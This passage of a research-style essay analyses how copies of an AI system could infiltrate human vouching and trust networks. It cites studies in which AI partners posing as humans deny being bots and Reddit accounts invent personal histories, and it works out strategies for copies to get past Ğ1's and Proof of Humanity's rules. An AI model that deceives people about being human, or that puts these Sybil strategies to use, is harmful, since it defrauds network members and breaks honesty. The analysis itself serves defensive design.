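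When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI system, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, because people reinterpret oddities once they know there is something to explain. But guessing would produce a score that high only about once in 16,000 tries, so the volunteers must have had real clues. Some had become suspicious during the week and then accepted the system's excuses or denials. A warning might therefore help members of a vouching network, though they wouldn't know, as the volunteers did, that exactly one of two friends was an AI system. Asking directly is little use, because when Gressel and colleagues put simple questions such as "Are you a bot?" to three commercial models playing a human character, none of them ever admitted to being an AI.

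The experiment measured friendship and one small favor, installing an app at a friend's request. That favor is something like vouching for the friend, since both take little effort and rely on trust. A vouch may be easier to get because it has no immediate downside for the voucher, or harder because other people can see it. The experiment did not measure how many people would answer a stranger in the first place, which matters a great deal for *g*, because its volunteers had agreed to chat every day.

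### What a friendship costs the attacker

Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations, most of them victims of human trafficking. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of staff made first contact with victims or built their trust. All 34 people interviewed from late 2024 onward said their operations used AI every day, mainly to polish, translate and draft messages. None described an AI system building trust with victims entirely on its own. They said the main obstacle was cost, because forced labor was still cheaper than the models.

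Fifteen minutes a day for a week is an hour and 45 minutes per friend. SybilLimit fails at about 100,000 attack edges in a network of a million people. If every conversation led to a friendship, one person holding one conversation at a time would need 175,000 hours to make 100,000 friends, or about 84 years of full-time work. The 260 or so people who handled the early conversations in that division could do it in about four months. They could do it much faster if they chatted with many people at once, since scam workers manage dozens of chats at a time.

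A large criminal organization could therefore have made this many friends without AI. Language models let someone with no workforce run the same campaign. They also remove the risk that police will raid the building where the workers live.

Existing safeguards offer little protection against this. Gressel and colleagues ran 250 invented romance-baiting conversations through three moderation tools, and the few messages flagged were all harmless. The tools look for threats, abuse and openly criminal requests, while these conversations consist of friendly messages. A video call is not a reliable check either, because scam operations routinely use face-swapping software for short "verification" calls, though each call does take up a worker's time and so adds to the work of maintaining a friendship.

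### Closeness and labels

*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on the very start of a friendship. In it, 492 students in Germany spent 15 minutes exchanging answers to a series of questions with a partner, either a person or an AI. When the questions were emotional and the students believed their partner was human, they felt closer to the AI than to real people. The researchers think this is because the AI's answers revealed more about its supposed self.

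PaLM 2, a language model Google released in 2023, had written those answers in advance for six invented characters, so everyone paired with a given character read the same replies. This suggests that an attacker may not need to tailor its first messages to each person. Unlike an AI system's replies in a live chat, these answers could not refer to anything a student had written.

When Kleinert and colleagues told students that their partner was an AI, the students felt less close to it and wrote shorter replies, but some closeness still developed. Copies would therefore probably make fewer friends if rules required AI accounts to identify themselves, though such rules would have no effect on a principal who ignores them.

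Researchers at the University of Zurich ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users invite others to challenge their opinions, without the users' consent. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments over about four months ending in early 2025. Some falsely claimed personal histories, such as having survived a sexual assault. Users who change their minds award the commenter a "delta", and the AI accounts collected more than 100. The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, and after an outcry the researchers decided not to publish their results.

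The Reddit experiment shows that people will engage with AI accounts outside a laboratory and publicly reward them. But people award a delta for one good argument, and they need not know or trust the account that made it. Counting deltas as vouches would have created more than 100 attack edges, while counting friendships might have created none.

### Friends that people know to be AI

Many people form relationships with AI systems without being deceived. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, November 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of those surveyed, 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. According to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026), 27% of adult internet users in the United States use AI for emotional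 or social purposes.

People's relationships with AI companions vary widely in strength. Nearly half of young Australians with AI friends rated the relationship high quality, compared with only 12% in Poland, and in most countries the most common rating was medium. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those with AI companions probably also have a human friend they could vouch for. The survey could not show whether AI companions replace human friends or add to them.

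Companions matter for trust graphs because everyone who uses the same companion app is talking to copies of one system with one principal. In a network of a million people like those in the survey, 330,000 would have used an AI companion. If three in ten of them recorded the companion as a trusted contact, they would create about 100,000 attack edges, enough to defeat SybilLimit. If they all used the same app, one company would control all those links.

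The 33% is the share of people open to friendship with an AI, but the survey had no question about whether they would vouch for one. A companion in a private app also has no account in anyone's vouching network, and its users may see no reason to give it one.

### Fake networks with human patterns

In *Beyond Individual Mimicry*, Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how well bots can hide if the links among them resemble a human network. They used their system, GraphMind, to simulate a network of 1,000 AI-driven accounts that followed, liked and commented on each other in human patterns. They then added 1,000 real Twitter users from an older collection and ran existing bot detectors on the mixture.

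In one comparison, three detectors that analyze several kinds of links classified 86% to 88% of accounts correctly with GraphMind's imitation of human patterns switched off, and 71% to 74% with it switched on. Half of the accounts were bots, so guessing would give 50%.

The detectors already had weaknesses before GraphMind made their task harder. On TwiBot-22, a large collection of Twitter accounts, five graph-based detectors had F1 scores between 45 and 58 out of 100. The F1 score combines the share of bots that a detector catches with the share of flagged accounts that are bots.

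No real person accepted a link from any of the bots, so the experiment does not measure attack edges. SybilLimit would admit none of the bots, however human their network looked. The results matter more for the extra checks that some sites use alongside graph defenses. For example, Yang and colleagues' test on Renren flagged an account only if its friends were almost never friends with each other (a clustering coefficient below 0.01). GraphMind's bots had coefficients above 0.3, like real Facebook users with a similar number of friends, so they would have escaped that test.

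Detectors that also examine what accounts write and when they post can do much better. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that combines writing style, account details, the sequence of each account's posts and replies, and the output of programs that recognize AI-written text. It correctly classified 98.46% and 97.50% of accounts in two public collections of AI-driven bots. However, it was trained on the same collections, while Bu and colleagues tested detectors on a kind of bot that was absent from the training data.

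Even a detector with 98.46% accuracy could flag more people than copies in a large network where copies are rare. If it were equally accurate on both, then among a million people and 10,000 copies it would catch about 9,850 copies and wrongly flag about 15,400 people. It would also have less data to analyze if copies made their friends through private messages and posted little in public.

### Estimating *g*

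Suppose a principal runs *N* copies, and each sends *R* friend requests. People accept a share *p* of them, and a share *d* of the resulting ties last long enough to count. Then the number of lasting friendships between people and copies is

*N* × *R* × *p* × *d*.

If every lasting friendship is a link in the trust graph, this is *g*, and the number of human friends per copy, *k*, is *R* × *p* × *d*.

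Suppose 1,000 copies join a network of a million people. Each sends 25 friend requests a day for 20 days, the pace of the 2011 Facebook bots, so *R* is 500. Let *p* be 19%, the share of strangers who accepted those bots' requests, and assume for *d* that one tie in five lasts. Each copy gets 95 acceptances and keeps 19 friends, for a total of 19,000 friendships. At ten Sybil identities per attack edge, SybilLimit would admit up to 190,000 of the principal's accounts, or 16% of all accepted accounts.

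These inputs are uncertain. People may accept requests from bots that can hold a conversation more often than they accepted requests from the Facebook bots, or less often if they have become more suspicious. The value of *d* is a guess. *R* depends largely on the site, which can limit how many requests an account sends. If it allowed 50 requests instead of 500, each copy would keep about two friends instead of 19.

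If the graph counts only formal vouches, the estimate needs one more factor, *v*, the share of lasting friends who vouch when asked. The table keeps the other assumptions and varies *v*. The 46% in the top row is the compliance rate for installing an app in Gressel and colleagues' study, and the other two values are arbitrary.

| Share of lasting friends who vouch (*v*) | Vouches for copies (*g*) | Vouches per copy (*k*) | Accounts SybilLimit could admit | Share of all accepted accounts |
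|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46% | 8,740 | 8.7 | 87,400 | 8% |
| 5% | 950 | 0.95 | 9,500 | 0.9% |
| 0.5% | 95 | 0.095 | 950 | 0.1% |

SybilLimit starts to exclude copies only when fewer than one lasting friend in 190 is willing to vouch. Above that rate, all 1,000 copies can get in, along with some others that have no friends. The damage is still small in the two lower rows, because 9,500 accounts would rarely change the result of a vote among a million people. The damage could be large if each account collected a monthly payment.

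### The human ceiling

The estimate puts no upper limit on *g*, but in practice the copies would start to compete for the same people. To gain 100,000 vouches with *v* at 5%, the principal would need about 105,000 copies. These would send more than 50 million requests within 20 days, or about 53 to each member of the network. If the other rates held, the average member would end up with two lasting AI friends. But people who received that many requests from strangers would probably not still accept 19% of them.

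Lack of time would also stop one person from befriending hundreds of AI copies, but the defenses fail at far fewer friendships per person. Someone who spends an hour a day on online contacts can give four of them 15 minutes each, the minimum in Gressel and colleagues' study. A million people could therefore maintain four million such friendships. In a network of that size, SybilLimit fails at 100,000 attack edges, and a large Sybil region can blend into the graph at roughly one million, or one per user. A week of chats leading to 100,000 friendships would take less than 11 minutes of the average member's time.

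Vouches can set a tighter limit. If a network has *n* honest members, and each gives an average of *b* vouches to accounts they have met only online, then

*g* ≤ *n* × *b*,

whatever the number of copies and however charming they are. Some of those vouches will go to real people, so *g* will normally be lower. For SybilLimit to keep working in a network of a million, *b* has to stay below about 0.1 if most of these vouches go to copies. In other words, no more than one member in ten can give such a vouch, if each of them gives only one.

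Since *b* is an average, a small number of careless members can raise it. If each member may have 30 links, as in SybilGuard's example, about 3,300 people, or one member in 300, would create 100,000 attack edges by giving all their links to copies. With a quota of five vouches, it would take 20,000 people, or one in 50.

A network could reduce *b* to zero by accepting vouches only between people who have met in person. But this would shut out real people who know the other members only online, as in many open-source projects and support groups. The rule is also hard to enforce, because software cannot easily check whether two members have met. A member who has grown fond of an online friend may falsely say they have met, and a principal can hire people to attend meetings on behalf of its accounts.

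Impersonation would also get around the ceiling. If a copy passes as Blake and asks Chloe to vouch for his new account, she believes she is vouching for someone she has met many times. Her vouch adds an attack edge without counting toward *b*.

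## How much a vouch from a copy proves

SybilLimit and the flow-based methods treat copies as fakes that vouch for each other dishonestly, but a copy can also vouch truthfully. Suppose 100 copies of one AI system each examine a newcomer's account and report that a separate running mind is behind it. All 100 statements may be sincere and correct, but whoever decides whether to accept the newcomer doesn't know that yet and has to judge how much the other 99 add to the first.

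If 100 copies had the same training and read the same records, the last 99 vouches may add almost nothing to the first. A script that fools one copy into thinking it has a mind will probably fool the rest.

### The effective number of vouches

Pollsters face a similar problem when they interview ten members of one family, who tell them less about a country than ten strangers would. The statistician Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook on surveys gives a correction for this, and Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applies it to panels of AI judges. If *k* now stands for the number of vouches (not human friends per copy), and ρ for the average correlation between the vouchers' errors, then the *k* vouches are worth

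*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent ones.

The formula comes from setting two error variances equal and solving for *n*. If each voucher's error has variance σ², the average of *n* independent judgments has an error variance of σ²/*n*, and the average of *k* judgments whose errors have pairwise correlation ρ has an error variance of σ²(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)/*k*.

For two vouchers who are each wrong in a share *p* of cases, the correlation is

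ρ = (share of cases in which both are wrong − *p*²) / (*p*(1 − *p*)).

Suppose two vouchers each misjudge 10% of newcomers. If their errors were independent, both would misjudge the same 1% of newcomers, and ρ, the correlation between their errors, would be zero. If both misjudge the same 9.1%, ρ is (0.091 − 0.01)/0.09, or 0.9.

| Correlation between errors (ρ) | What 100 vouches are worth | Most that any number of vouches can be worth (1/ρ) |
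|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | No limit |
| 0.01 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 halves the value of 100 vouches. Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied how correlation limits the value of combined estimates in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, and found that these limits tend to be remarkably low. Requiring more vouches therefore gives a network little extra protection against copies. At ρ = 0.75, ten vouches are worth 1.29 independent ones, and 100 are worth 1.33.

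### How to measure ρ

To work out ρ, a network needs test cases with known answers, such as accounts it has already confirmed to be genuine or fake. It can't rely on how often copies agree, because accurate vouchers agree simply by being right. Each copy has to judge every case without seeing the other verdicts. The network then marks each verdict right or wrong, calculates the correlation between these marks for every pair of copies, and takes the average.

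Kohli's estimates settled after about 200 cases, but the judges in that study were wrong on about a third of them. If copies misjudge only 1% of accounts, it would take more than 6,000 cases to produce as many errors. The cases also have to resemble the ones the copies will judge in practice, including fakes designed to fool them. Good test cases are especially scarce for the claim that a newcomer has no other account, because the only known second accounts are the ones a network has caught.

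### Copies that are wrong together

In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) tested copies on a task somewhat like vouching: judging others from their behavior. Language models read the opening rounds of 250 games of Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and inferred which of two secret conventions each player used for hints. The only evidence of a player's convention was the player's response to a hint.

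For players who had received a hint, a single copy of Claude Opus 5.5 was wrong 11.5% of the time. Three copies were all wrong 9% of the time, whereas three independent observers with the same individual error rate would all be wrong about 0.15% of the time. A single copy of GPT-5.4-mini, a much weaker model, was wrong 32% of the time, and three copies were all wrong 16% of the time. Using the better model cut individual errors by almost two-thirds, but joint errors by less than half.

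Beaumaster and Schrater calculate how many independent observers would all fail together as often as three copies do. Three copies of GPT-5.4-mini are equivalent to 1.64 observers, and three of Opus 5.5 to 1.11. This measure differs from Kish's, but the Opus figures also imply that ρ is at least 0.75, because any two copies must both be wrong at least as often as all three are. With ρ that high, 100 copies are equivalent to at most 1.33 independent vouchers. At its highest reasoning setting, Opus 5.5 wrote 13 times as much per answer but was no more accurate on these players, and three copies were equivalent to 1.10 observers.

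When Opus 5.5 had no evidence about a player, 89% of its answers named the convention that the instructions listed first. Copies asked whether a newcomer holds a second account would often lack evidence too, so a unanimous answer from them could be a single shared guess.

Using different models helps somewhat. Three observers from different Claude models were equivalent to 1.48 independent ones, and teams that also included GPT-5.4-mini were equivalent to 1.63. Kohli tested nine models from seven developers on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. People aren't independent either, but Kohli estimates that ten human answers to the same kinds of questions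 are equivalent to four to six independent ones.

Other panels had different correlations. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product data for online shops, reports a correlation of 0.36 among 21 combinations of models and instructions, so together they were worth about 2.6 independent votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges on the RewardBench benchmark, so they were worth about 3.5. Kohli's panel had a correlation of 0.44 on questions from the same benchmark. A network would therefore have to measure ρ for its own vouchers and the kind of decision they make.

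### When everyone agrees

Under Kish's formula, an extra vouch never counts against a newcomer. But if all the copies might have the same hidden fault, too much agreement can be a warning. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues analyzed this effect in *Too good to be true* (2016), with examples from archaeology, law and cryptography.

Suppose half of all newcomers are genuine. Copies normally vouch for 90% of genuine newcomers and 10% of fakes, and their errors are independent. There is also a 1% chance that a fault makes every copy vouch for everyone. If three copies are asked and all vouch for a newcomer, the chance that the newcomer is genuine rises from 50% to 98.5%. If 20 are asked and all vouch, the chance is only 93%, and with 100 it is back to 50%. A hundred working copies would almost never all vouch for the same newcomer, even a genuine one, so the fault becomes the more likely explanation.

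### Do AI systems favor their own kind?

Shared errors would do more damage if they all favored other AI accounts. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalyzed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which five language models chose between a human-written and a model-written description of the same product, research paper or film. The five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges did so 36% of the time.

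Żatuchin then tested whether models favored their own text even more than other models did. The difference was 1.9 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of −0.8 to 4.6, so there may be no such preference. The five models date from 2024 or earlier, and Żatuchin owns a company whose business depends partly on whether models have the same preferences.

The wider research Żatuchin reviews is mixed. Panickssery and colleagues linked models' preference for their own text to an ability to recognize it, but later studies by Davidson and colleagues and by Bai and colleagues found no consistent ability to do so. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave 20 AI judges pairs of equally good answers; eight favored their own answers and nine marked their own down. Several studies found that judges favor answers from related models by 3 to 12 percentage points.

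None of these experiments involved vouching for an account. They are most relevant to a network where members judge newcomers by a written introduction. Honest AI members there would probably prefer introductions written by AI, whichever system wrote them, which would put people who write their own at a disadvantage. The weak evidence for self-preference is not very reassuring, because copies don't need to recognize each other's style to collude if their principal gives them a list of accounts.

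Copies may also influence each other if they can see one another's vouches. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 freely downloadable models questions along with the same wrong answer from seven other participants. The models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time when the participants were unlabeled, 17.4% when they were labeled AI assistants and 11.8% when they were labeled human. When the models reasoned step by step, they adopted the unlabeled participants' answer only 6.7% of the time, and the AI label no longer made a reliable difference. A network can avoid much of this influence by keeping vouches secret until all of them are in.

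### Discounts for pairs

Some crowdfunding platforms that use quadratic funding already give less weight to support from people who tend to act together. In quadratic funding, a sponsor adds a subsidy to donations and rewards projects with many supporters. A project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. One person who gives $100 brings in no subsidy, since (√100)² is 100. But 100 people who give $1 each raise the total to 100², or $10,000, including a $9,900 subsidy. A principal with $100 and 100 copies could collect the same subsidy for its own project. In practice, the sponsor's fund is limited, so platforms scale all subsidies down in proportion.

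Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a discount in *Pairwise coordination subsidies* (2019). Buterin starts by splitting the subsidy into amounts for each pair of donors. If two people give *a* and *b* to the same project, their pair brings in 2√(*ab*). The proposal multiplies this by

*M* / (*M* + *T*),

where *T* is the sum of √(*ab*) over all the projects that both donors support, and *M* is an amount the organizers choose. The more two donors give to the same projects, the less their agreement earns. The table shows the results with *M* at $1.

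| What the copies do | Subsidy without the discount | Subsidy with the discount |
|---|---|---|
| 100 copies give $1 each to one project | $9,900 | $4,950 |
| 100 copies give $1 each to each of ten projects | $99,000 | $9,000 |
| 100 copies give $100 each to one project | $990,000 | $9,802 |
| 1,000 copies give $1 each to one project | $999,000 | $499,500 |

No pair can bring in more than 2*M*, so with *M* set at $1, 100 accounts cannot collect more than $9,900, however much they donate. This limit works well against a rich attacker with few accounts but badly against copies, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of accounts. Buterin also suggested a lower *M* for accounts with weaker proof that they belong to a unique individual, which would reduce the problem if copies could not obtain stronger proof.

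A vouching network could use the same rule by setting *T* to the number of newcomers that two members have both vouched for. A commenter on Buterin's post suggested a similar rule for elections, under which two people's votes would count for less the more often they had voted alike.

### Discounts for groups

In *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding*, Miller, Weyl and Erichsen (2023) reported that the pairwise discount does not meet their definition of resistance to collusion. They proposed sorting donors into groups and rewarding agreement between groups instead of between individuals. In *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025) described the version of this method that the crowdfunding platform Gitcoin adopted.

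For each pair of groups, Gitcoin's formula adds up the donations from people who belong only to the first and, separately, the donations from people who belong only to the second. It multiplies the two sums, takes the square root and doubles the result. The project's subsidy is the total over all pairs.

Suppose 100 copies in one group give $1 each to a project. If nobody else gives, the subsidy is zero. If one person from another group also gives $1, the subsidy is 2 × √(100 × 1), or $20, compared with $10,100 under ordinary quadratic funding. A single account that gave $100 would have the same effect as the 100 copies, so a principal gains nothing by making copies that stay in one group. If 100 people from four separate groups of 25 give $1 each, there are six pairs of groups, and the subsidy is 6 × 2 × √(25 × 25), or $300.

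The formula therefore works only if the platform puts the copies in the same group. Gitcoin had little information about its donors, and at first it considered grouping people who supported exactly the same projects. A principal could easily have defeated this by having each copy add tiny donations to a different mix of other projects. With 20 projects in a round, 524,288 mixes include the principal's own project.

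Gitcoin instead treated the donors to each project as a group. Someone who gives to several projects belongs to several groups, and the formula divides that person's weight among them in proportion to the money given. Copies that support only their principal's project then earn it no subsidy, but they can still earn it a small one by also giving to other projects. Suppose each of 100 copies gives 50 cents to the principal's project and 50 cents to one of 20 other projects, so that five copies support each of the 20. The principal's project receives $475 in subsidy, compared with $4,950 under ordinary quadratic funding, and the copies have given $50 to other people's projects.

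This version lacks the mathematical guarantee of an earlier design by Miller and Weyl, which took extra square roots. That design made payments so even that Gitcoin's staff and users doubted it was rewarding good projects. Organizers used the later version, alone or blended with ordinary quadratic funding, in 32 of the 38 rounds after its introduction and gave out about $4 million. When Giveth, another platform, tried the group method on data from its past rounds, the method moved money from the top projects to a wider range of others.

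### Groups that agree for good reasons

Both discounts treat agreement as a sign that people are not independent. A volunteer organizer whom Miller, Weyl and Kanich interviewed objected that donors may each have decided to support the same projects after watching them deliver round after round. The formula penalizes these donors for independently reaching the same conclusion. Someone replying to Buterin's post raised the case of people who always support climate projects. Buterin answered that close groups already have ways to cooperate, such as social pressure, and so need the subsidy less.

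Buterin's discount for agreement makes sense for subsidies, but not for vouches, which are meant to help establish a fact. Accurate vouchers agree more often than inaccurate ones, so the discount would take more weight from the accurate ones. Two independent vouchers who are each right 95% of the time agree in 90.5% of cases, while two who are each right 60% of the time agree in 52%.

Such a discount would also hurt people whose acquaintances all know each other, such as recent immigrants from one village. Graph defenses already tend to treat these close communities as suspect. Digital minds could also object that a permanent discount for shared origin ignores how copies diverge. Two copies start out nearly identical, but after one has spent a year scheduling hospital staff and the other a year handling shipping claims, they have different memories and may notice different things about a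 newcomer.

Alvin Goldman argued that a novice shouldn't simply side with the larger group when experts disagree, partly because opinions that are not independent add nothing. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, argues that such opinions can add something. In Kish's formula, a second vouch adds nothing only if the correlation ρ is exactly 1. At ρ = 0.9, it adds about 5% as much as the first.

### Correlation instead of kinship

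A network can meet much of the fairness objection by discounting vouches according to the measured correlation between errors, whatever its cause. Suppose 20 villagers vouch for a newcomer, and tests show that their errors have a correlation of 0.1. Their vouches count as 6.9 independent ones. Vouches from 20 copies with a correlation of 0.75 count as 1.3. If separate experience later lowered the copies' correlation to 0.3, their vouches would count as 3.0 under the same rule.

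Shared origin does not reliably predict this correlation. In Kohli's panel, two models from the same developer had correlations of about 0.44, only slightly above the average of 0.39 for models from different developers. Each of the three most correlated pairs joined models from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the companies had announced no link between them. Origin mattered more in *SynthAVE*, where the correlation was 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them. A network could therefore use shared origin as a first estimate for new vouchers and replace that estimate once test results are available.

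Beaumaster and Schrater found a similar pattern among people in records from a large forecasting project. Forecasters with the same training were no more likely to be wrong together than those with different training. But forecasters on the same team, who could see each other's predictions, were wrong together 15% more often than forecasters on different teams. People may have chosen their teammates, so the shared predictions may not explain all of the difference.

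Little evidence so far suggests that copies of an AI system diverge enough to matter. Rewording the instructions or adding randomness barely changed the correlation in Kohli's panel, and asking the models to reason step by step raised it from 0.39 to 0.46. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that AI agents working together become more alike and make more of the same errors. In a hiring task, one biased agent made others biased, and they stayed biased after the researchers removed that agent. But none of these experiments gave copies months of separate work, so they don't show how independent copies could become.

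Measured correlation can also mislead when copies share a principal, because it describes past errors and the principal can change what its copies do. The copies could judge test cases honestly, with a few random mistakes to keep ρ low, and then all vouch for the same fake account. Hiding the test cases among ordinary applications would not prevent this, because the principal knows which fake is its own. A network that knows several vouchers share a principal is therefore safer counting their vouches as one, whatever their measured correlation.

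## Limits and penalties for those who vouch

Networks rarely know which of their members share a principal, so they usually can't count those members' vouches as one. Some working schemes instead try to keep vouches scarce by requiring several for each newcomer, limiting how many a member can give or letting them expire. Others try to deter careless vouching by punishing members who vouch for fakes.

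### Rules in force

Ğ1, a digital currency that began in France in 2017, pays every member the same amount each day, so a second account means a second income. It runs on software called Duniter. According to Duniter's *Web of trust*, a newcomer needs vouches, called certifications, from five members. Each member can have up to 100 certifications in force and must wait five days between giving one and the next. Certifications expire after two years, and members must renew their membership every year. Ğ1 moved to a new version of the software in March 2026. *Mise à jour de DUNITER de la version 1 à la version 2*, a leaflet for users, lists the five certifications, the quota and both expiry periods as rules that would stay the same.

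Proof of Humanity is an online register of people that other services can use to distribute votes or payments. Kleros' *Proof of Humanity FAQ* explains that an applicant submits a name, a photo and a video, pays a deposit and finds one registered person to vouch for them. Anyone then has three and a half days to challenge the application, and Kleros' online court settles disputes. Successful applicants get the deposit back. If the court rejects an applicant as a Sybil identity or an identity thief, everyone who vouched for that applicant is removed from the register. Registrations last one year.

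BrightID issues badges that apps can ask their users for. For its Bitu badge, users mark each contact as "already known", "just met" or "suspicious", and only "already known" links count. According to BrightID's *Bitu 验证*, a user gains one point for each known contact who already has the badge. The user loses five points if somebody reports them, or if a contact they marked as known marks them as suspicious. They also lose one point whenever a known contact receives a penalty. Each app decides what score it requires.

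The programmer Mitchell Hashimoto released Vouch in February 2026 to control who can contribute to open-source software projects. In a description reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Vouch* (2026), Hashimoto blames AI tools for letting people submit plausible but worthless code with hardly any effort. Each project keeps a text file of users it has vouched for or denounced, and can automatically turn away anyone it hasn't vouched for. "I'm not the value police for the world," Hashimoto wrote in an announcement quoted in Willison's *Vouch* (2026), and each project decides whom to vouch for and how.

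### How copies get past a five-vouch rule

Suppose a network requires five vouches for each new member, and a principal wants to bring in copies of an AI system. Five people have to vouch for the first copy. The second copy needs only four people, because the first copy can vouch for it. The third needs three people, the fourth two and the fifth one. After these 15 human vouches, the five copies can admit all later copies without any human vouching.

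A lifetime quota stops AI copies from admitting more copies indefinitely only if it is lower than the number of vouches a newcomer needs. If a newcomer needs five vouches and the quota is five, the five latest copies can always admit the next one. If the quota is four, each new copy uses five vouches and adds four, so humans have to supply an average of one vouch per copy.

But the same arithmetic applies to people. A network of 1,000 founders with four vouches each starts with 4,000 vouches and loses one with every newcomer, so it stops growing at about 5,000 members. If all members have the same right to vouch, any quota that lets people keep joining also lets copies admit each other.

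Ğ1's quota of 100 vouches is far above both the five a newcomer needs and the number members use on average. In September 2023, the currency had 8,449 members and 98,756 active certifications, or about 12 per member.

The five-day wait slows copies down more than the quota does. If every copy gives a certification as soon as the rules allow, *n* copies can admit about *n*/5 more every five days. Leaving aside Ğ1's other rules, five copies could become ten after 25 days, about 100 after 95 days and more than 8,449 after 220 days. Ğ1's human members took six and a half years to grow from 59 to 8,449. Duniter's *Deep-dive into the Web of Trust* explains that the wait should be long enough for the honest network to grow at least as fast as a Sybil region. This would work if honest members gave certifications as often as the rules allow, but most don't.

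Expiry alone doesn't stop the copies either, because they can always renew each other's certifications on time. It helps only when combined with Ğ1's last rule, which concerns distance.

### Ğ1's distance rule

The distance rule limits how far an account can be from the center of the network. Duniter calls members "referent" if they have both given and received at least *N*^(1/5) certifications, where *N* is the number of members. For 8,449 members, that means seven. To join or renew, an account must be within five steps of at least 80% of the referent members, following certifications from giver to receiver.

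Suppose 80% of the referent members can reach the first five copies within three steps. Copies that these five admit are then four steps away, and the copies that those admit are five steps away. Any copy further away fails the test, so the Sybil region can't become an endless chain.

A Sybil region can still become very wide. Duniter published a formula for the region's maximum size, which seems to assume that each new fake gets all five certifications from the previous generation. Isenmann (2025), in *Analysis of the Sybil defense of Duniter-based cryptocurrencies*, found a better strategy for the attacker. A new fake needs only one certification from the previous generation to stay close enough to the center, and it can get the other four from fakes in its own generation that joined just before it. The previous generation can then certify almost five times as many new fakes.

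The table applies both calculations to the five copies in the example. They used ten of their 500 certifications on each other, and starting Isenmann's pattern takes another ten, which leaves 480.

| Steps to spare | Further copies by Duniter's formula | Further copies by Isenmann's strategy |
|---|---|---|
| One | 95 | 480 |
| Two | 1,995 | 46,560 |

These figures ignore the five-day wait. Isenmann's strategy also works only if each of the first five copies is close enough to the referent members on its own. If those five had one step to spare, they would need about 16 months to give out all their certifications. At the end, 15 human vouches would have let in 485 copies, or about 32 per vouch. SybilLimit lets in about ten per attack edge.

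If one well-placed person certifies another copy, existing copies can supply the other four certifications, and the new copy then has 100 of its own to give. Each further human vouch would therefore add about 100 copies. Fewer than 100 human vouches, out of nearly 99,000 in the network, would be enough for the copies to match the 8,449 members in number.

Isenmann also tested the rules on the actual Ğ1 network of April 2020, which had 2,590 members. Among 100,000 random groups of five members, most could add about 100 fakes, and a few could add about 1,500. The attackers in this test used a simple strategy in which all five certifications come from the previous generation. Isenmann calls this strategy inefficient, so a more efficient one could add more fakes. If every referent member had certified all five attackers, the rules would allow about 20 billion fakes, but nobody could get that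 many certifications from people who know them.

Lowering the quota would help more than any of the other changes. If members could give only 12 certifications, the current average, Isenmann's strategy would yield 40 further copies with one step to spare and 360 with two. But the most active human members would then have to stop vouching, and the network would grow more slowly.

The distance rule makes expiry useful. If people let all their certifications of copies lapse, no path leads from honest members to the copies, and the copies fail the distance test when they next renew. Duniter suggests that members could deliberately cut off an attack this way. But the principal needs only one remaining path, so a single well-connected person who renews a certification every two years could keep a whole Sybil region attached.

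Copies might even use the distance rule to remove honest members, an attack Isenmann warns about. Suppose there are 2,000 honest referent members, and 501 copies become referent by certifying each other and nobody honest. An honest member is then within reach of at most 2,000 of the 2,501 referent members, just under 80%, and fails the test at the next yearly renewal.

Duniter is designed to slow attacks enough for members to notice them and to keep the extra money they create too small to matter. Fraud by small groups is left to the community. A few hundred AI copies in a network of thousands might be tolerable for a currency by that standard, but they could still swing a close vote.

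### One vouch and a video

Proof of Humanity requires only one vouch, so one registered copy can vouch for the next. A member's vouch can support only one application at a time and can't be reused for at least three and a half days. The number of copies could still double every three and a half days, turning one copy into 1,024 in 35 days. Because the vouch is a weak barrier, most of the protection has to come from the video and the people who check it.

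Checkers can compare faces and voices to find someone who has registered twice. A principal could avoid detection by generating a different face and voice for each copy. Proof of Humanity advertises itself as AI-resistant and lists social-graph analysis as vulnerable to advances in AI. Kleros is more cautious and acknowledges that if software can no longer detect faked videos, the register will have to require other evidence, but it doesn't specify what.

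### What a stake has to cost

A stake is money that a voucher loses if the vouch proves false. Suppose a fake identity earns its owner $120, and the network catches 30% of fakes. If *S* is the stake, the attacker loses an average of 0.3 × *S* on each fake. For cheating not to pay, this has to exceed the gain:

0.3 × *S* > $120, so *S* > $400.

This assumes the attacker keeps the $120 even when caught, for example because the network paid it out earlier. If the network catches fakes before paying them, the attacker earns the $120 in only 70% of cases, so a stake above $280 is enough.

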